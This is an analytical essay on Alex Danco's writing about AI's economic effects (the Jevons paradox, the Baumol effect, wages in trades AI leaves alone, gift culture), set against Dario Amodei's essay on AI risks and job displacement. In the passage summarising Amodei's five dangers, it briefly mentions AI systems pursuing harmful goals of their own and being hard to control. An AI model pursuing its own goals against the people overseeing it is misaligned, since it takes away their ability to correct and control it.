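Danco (2025) opens *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury* with an example he credits to Marc Andreessen. If you knock a hole in your wall in the United States, it is probably cheaper to cover it with a flatscreen television than to hire a handyman. Factories have become far better at making televisions, but patching a wall takes about as long as it ever did.

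Danco expects AI to create many more price gaps like this. AI makes some services much cheaper, so people buy far more of them, and the growing businesses create new jobs that pay well. Other employers then have to raise wages to keep their staff, so services that AI barely touches become more expensive. He expects something similar within a single job, with people paying mainly for the part that still needs a human.

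### Cheaper services and the Jevons paradox

The claim that people will buy far more rests on the Jevons paradox, which Danco sums up as "We'll spend more on what gets more productive". His main example is computing. A transistor cost about a dollar in 1965 and now costs a tiny fraction of a cent. At the old price, computers made sense for military calculations and company payrolls. As the price fell, transistors went into word processors, then thermostats and greeting cards, and eventually disposable shipping tags that transmit their location once.

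Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Suppose a service charges $10 to check a contract and sells 100 checks, for $1,000 in all. AI then cuts the price to $1. If customers buy 500 checks, they spend only $500. They would have to buy more than 1,000, over ten times as many as before, for total spending to rise. Danco tells readers to look for services that people could plausibly use ten times as much, and he suggests legal services, but he doesn't show how many others would qualify.

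A week later, a16z's *Jevons or Bust* looked for the effect in the market for AI itself, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that a16z has invested in. The price of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, had fallen to about a third of its February level while use had grown fivefold, so spending had risen by about two-thirds. *Jevons or Bust* acknowledged that the data was incomplete and that nobody yet knew whether the huge investment in AI would pay off. Models also improved during those months, so customers might have bought more even at the old price.

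But more spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean more work for people. Companies once employed rooms full of clerks to do calculations by hand. The world now does vastly more calculation, but the clerks' jobs are gone. New jobs replaced them, but that was a separate development that cheaper computing didn't guarantee.

Danco also gets Jevons slightly wrong. He writes that the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that people used more coal as it became cheaper and faster to produce. The writer Cal Newport explains that Jevons was writing about more efficient steam engines. Jevons argued that engines that burned less coal for the same power would not save coal, because people would find so many more uses for steam.

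Jevons claimed that people may need more coal after learning to use less of it for each task, which is more surprising than people burning more coal when it gets cheaper. In the argument about jobs, programmers' time is like the coal, because AI reduces the time each task takes. In Newport's example, one programmer can now do the work of five, so there will be more jobs for programmers only if customers want more than five times as much software.

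### Why untouched services cost more

Danco explains the rest of the price gap with the Baumol effect. About a century after Jevons, the economist William Baumol asked why so many orchestras and theaters were running out of money. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it ever did, but musicians can leave for other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere.

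Suppose printers and tailors each earn $20 an hour and make 10 units an hour, so the labor in each unit costs $2. New machines let the printers make 20 units an hour, and print shops start paying $30 an hour. The labor in a printed unit now costs $1.50. Tailors could leave for the print shops, so their employers have to pay $30 too. But the tailors still make only 10 units an hour, so the labor in each of their units now costs $3.

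The tailors are better off, because an hour's pay now buys 20 printed units instead of 10 and still buys 10 sewn ones. This is what Danco means when he says the Baumol effect is how wealth gets spread around. But someone whose income hasn't risen, such as a retiree on a fixed pension, can afford less tailoring. Danco says people will consume more of these services anyway because society as a whole is richer, but that holds only for people who share in the gains.

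In the example from his title, data centers need so much cooling equipment that a technician who can earn $150 an hour installing it won't repair a home air conditioner for less. Apprentices who might have become plumbers learn to install cooling systems instead, which makes plumbing more expensive too. The technicians' pay rises because data centers want to hire them, and this doesn't require anyone to become more productive. Their raise could disappear when the construction boom ends, whereas tailors would keep theirs for as long as print shops could hire them at the higher wage.

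### If displaced workers want the same jobs

Danco acknowledges that the Baumol effect depends on growth across the whole economy, including new opportunities for workers, and not just on a change in which industry is more productive. He mostly assumes that AI will bring this growth. If it doesn't, wages in trades that AI doesn't touch could fall.

In the example, suppose 100 printers made a total of 1,000 units an hour, and the lower price raises demand only to 1,200. Sixty printers can now do all the work. If the other 40 look for jobs as tailors, employers have no reason to offer $30 an hour and may be able to pay less than the original $20. At $15 an hour, a sewn unit would cost $1.50. Sewing would have become cheaper, even though AI hadn't changed how it was done, because more people were desperate for the work.

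Danco also uses the example of dog walking, which is especially exposed to changes in the rest of the job market because almost anyone can start doing it. His dog walker would earn more if AI created plenty of better jobs, but would face many new competitors if it put office workers out of work.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI is likely to displace workers on a large scale. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that farm machinery affected jobs much as Danco's theory would suggest. When machines did 90 percent of a farmer's job, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent and earn more. Once machines did nearly everything, people moved to factories and later to offices.

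Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat. Farm machinery replaced one kind of work, but AI is becoming capable of most mental work, including many of the new jobs displaced workers would normally move into. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one field may not find it in the others either. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He expects AI to replace physical work later, but not much later, because it will speed up the development of robots.

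### The last 1 percent of a job

In his essay, Danco applies the Baumol effect within a single job. He expects governments to protect employment by requiring a human to perform or approve certain safety tasks. AI would then do most of the job quickly, and the employer would have to pay well for the small part reserved for a person.

He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compared radiologists to the people who sat in the front of early driverless taxis in case something went wrong. If AI does 99 percent of a job and only someone with years of training can do the rest, the job can't be finished without that person, who can charge a great deal. Patel said he was speculating and had no idea how radiologists work. He also said wages might rise until AI could do 99 percent of the job, then collapse when it could do the last 1 percent.

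Amodei's reason to expect the collapse is that AI companies look for tasks their models do badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. For example, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this weakness was permanent, but developers soon fixed most such problems. A skill that is valuable because AI lacks it may therefore be a poor basis for a career. A legal requirement for human approval would last longer because it wouldn't depend on how good the AI was, but customers would then be paying for the requirement as well as the skill.

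The number of people who benefit also depends on demand. If humans do only 1 percent of the work on each task, there must be 100 times as many tasks to keep everyone in an occupation working the same hours. Radiologists could become very well paid while hospitals employed far fewer of them.

Danco himself sees a limit to the theory. The Baumol effect works because people can move between jobs, which forces employers to compete for them. He suggests that these last human skills may eventually become so specialized that workers can no longer switch between them. A raise in one occupation would then do little for wages in the rest. Such specialization partly answers the worry about displaced workers, since a laid-off accountant can't easily compete with a radiologist. But it protects only people who already have a specialized skill, and the accountant could still compete with dog walkers.

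Early evidence shows little effect on overall employment. In *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported on a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper that drew on four surveys. More than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. Lichtenberg also reported an exception from Stanford researchers, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

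The survey results count against the idea that AI had already put large numbers of people out of work, but Amodei agrees that it probably hadn't. They also don't test Danco's prediction, which is about pay in jobs that AI leaves alone. A better test would track the wages of dog walkers and repair technicians, along with the number of people entering those jobs. Pay should rise if Danco is right, because workers have better options elsewhere, but fall if displacement is the stronger force, as more people enter these jobs.

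### Gift culture

Amodei published his essay on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. Danco replied nine days later. He wrote about gifts, though he could have answered Amodei's section on jobs with the argument from his AC essay.

In *Gift Culture and the Intelligence Threshold*, Danco (2026) agrees with Amodei that the arrival of powerful AI is a "rite of passage" that will test humanity. Danco points out that people have long experience with rites of passage. They give presents when someone is taking on a new role, at birthdays, weddings, housewarmings and baby showers. A bassinet helps with the baby, but it also shows the new parents that others have been through the same sleepless nights. Danco thinks the gift renews the giver's strength as well.

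Danco quotes a passage from *The Gift* in which the American writer Lewis Hyde says that anything kept within a boundary eventually runs out, while a gift that passes out of sight and later returns gives people new energy. Danco applies this to the new parents, who would tire if they did the job alone but can get help from people who were once helped themselves. He hopes that those who become comfortable with AI early will help everyone else in the same way.

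Danco had this idea before he joined a16z. While at Shopify, he argued that information takes almost no effort to send but does take effort to receive, and that gifts make listening easier. He said that a gift carries the meaning its giver attaches to it, whereas a buyer decides what a purchase means. That claim is too strong, since people often misunderstand gifts. But it is plausible that people listen more generously to a friend who has brought them something than to a stranger with advice.

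His main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI bots that attracted wide attention the weekend before his essay appeared. Danco thought the important event was people making jokes and building things for the bots, including a dating site called "Tinder for Clankers" ("clanker" is slang for a robot). He saw the jokes and projects as gifts to the other people watching as much as to the bots, and insisted that they helped prepare everyone to live with new kinds of intelligence.

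Danco thinks the same thing happened with the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. People had expected it to be frightening when AI passed, but hardly anyone noticed. He credits the funny AI pictures and videos people had been sending one another. In 2026, he expected vibe coding, in which people build software by describing what they want to an AI, to have the same effect. Someone who makes a small program for learning the piano and gives it away may encourage a stranger to try something new.

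This is probably partly true. People often learn to use a new tool by playing with it and copying their friends, and a joke is less intimidating than a training course. But Danco offers no evidence that the jokes caused people to adapt. They may have joked because they already felt comfortable, or ignored AI passing the Turing test because it made little difference to their daily lives. Moltbook is also an awkward example, because by his own account people soon filled it with shock posts and promotions for joke cryptocurrencies.

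He also says that a gift temporarily lowers our defenses, which he treats as an advantage. That is true of a relative's gift at a baby shower, but a company that gives away an AI product may want people to lower their defenses so that they come to depend on it and pay later. AI companies give away a great deal, but Danco doesn't discuss how to tell these two kinds of gift apart.

### What the reply to Amodei leaves out

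Danco leaves out the sentence that follows the one he quotes, in which Amodei says humanity is about to receive enormous power and doubts that its "social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough to handle it. Amodei is asking whether institutions can control a dangerous technology. Danco asks instead whether people will help one another get used to it, which he calls "the real test of our humanity".

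Amodei lists five kinds of danger. AI systems might pursue harmful goals of their own. Terrorists might use them to kill large numbers of people. A dictator or company might use them to seize power. AI could also cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people. Rapid change could have harmful side effects that are hard to foresee. He proposes responses such as limits on chip exports, laws that make AI companies disclose more about their models, and higher taxes on those who gain most.

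Gifts have little to do with most of the risks Amodei describes. A culture of generous joking won't stop someone from building a biological weapon or make an AI system easier to control. Amodei also criticizes "doomerism" and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, so Danco can't answer him with optimism alone.

Danco and Amodei come closest to agreeing on the question of purpose, which Amodei includes among the side effects of AI. Amodei thinks people can find meaning in stories and projects they love even if AI is better at everything, provided society stops tying self-worth to economic value. Danco's shared passion projects are a good example of how that might work. But Amodei also worries that people could become addicted to AI or let it direct their lives, and in those cases being more guarded would help.

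In his essay, Danco mentions people who fear disaster from AI only in passing, when he says society handled the Turing test well, "doomers aside". His interviews and other essays don't appear to include his views on AI safety or regulation. In his AC essay, he predicts laws requiring human approval but doesn't say whether he would support them.

Danco was more open about AI's downsides three weeks later, in his essay on David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*. He wrote that AI would make everyone a beginner again, and that people "may lose their jobs, their self image". The novel follows students at a tennis academy and recovering addicts in a nearby halfway house. Danco concludes from it that people become serious, and then optimistic, by struggling for something larger than themselves and looking ridiculous as they do.

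This is reasonable encouragement for a founder, and Danco addresses it mainly to people in technology. But someone who loses a job to AI hasn't chosen the struggle and still has to pay the rent. Danco recommends reading the novel, while Amodei suggests that companies might one day keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value.
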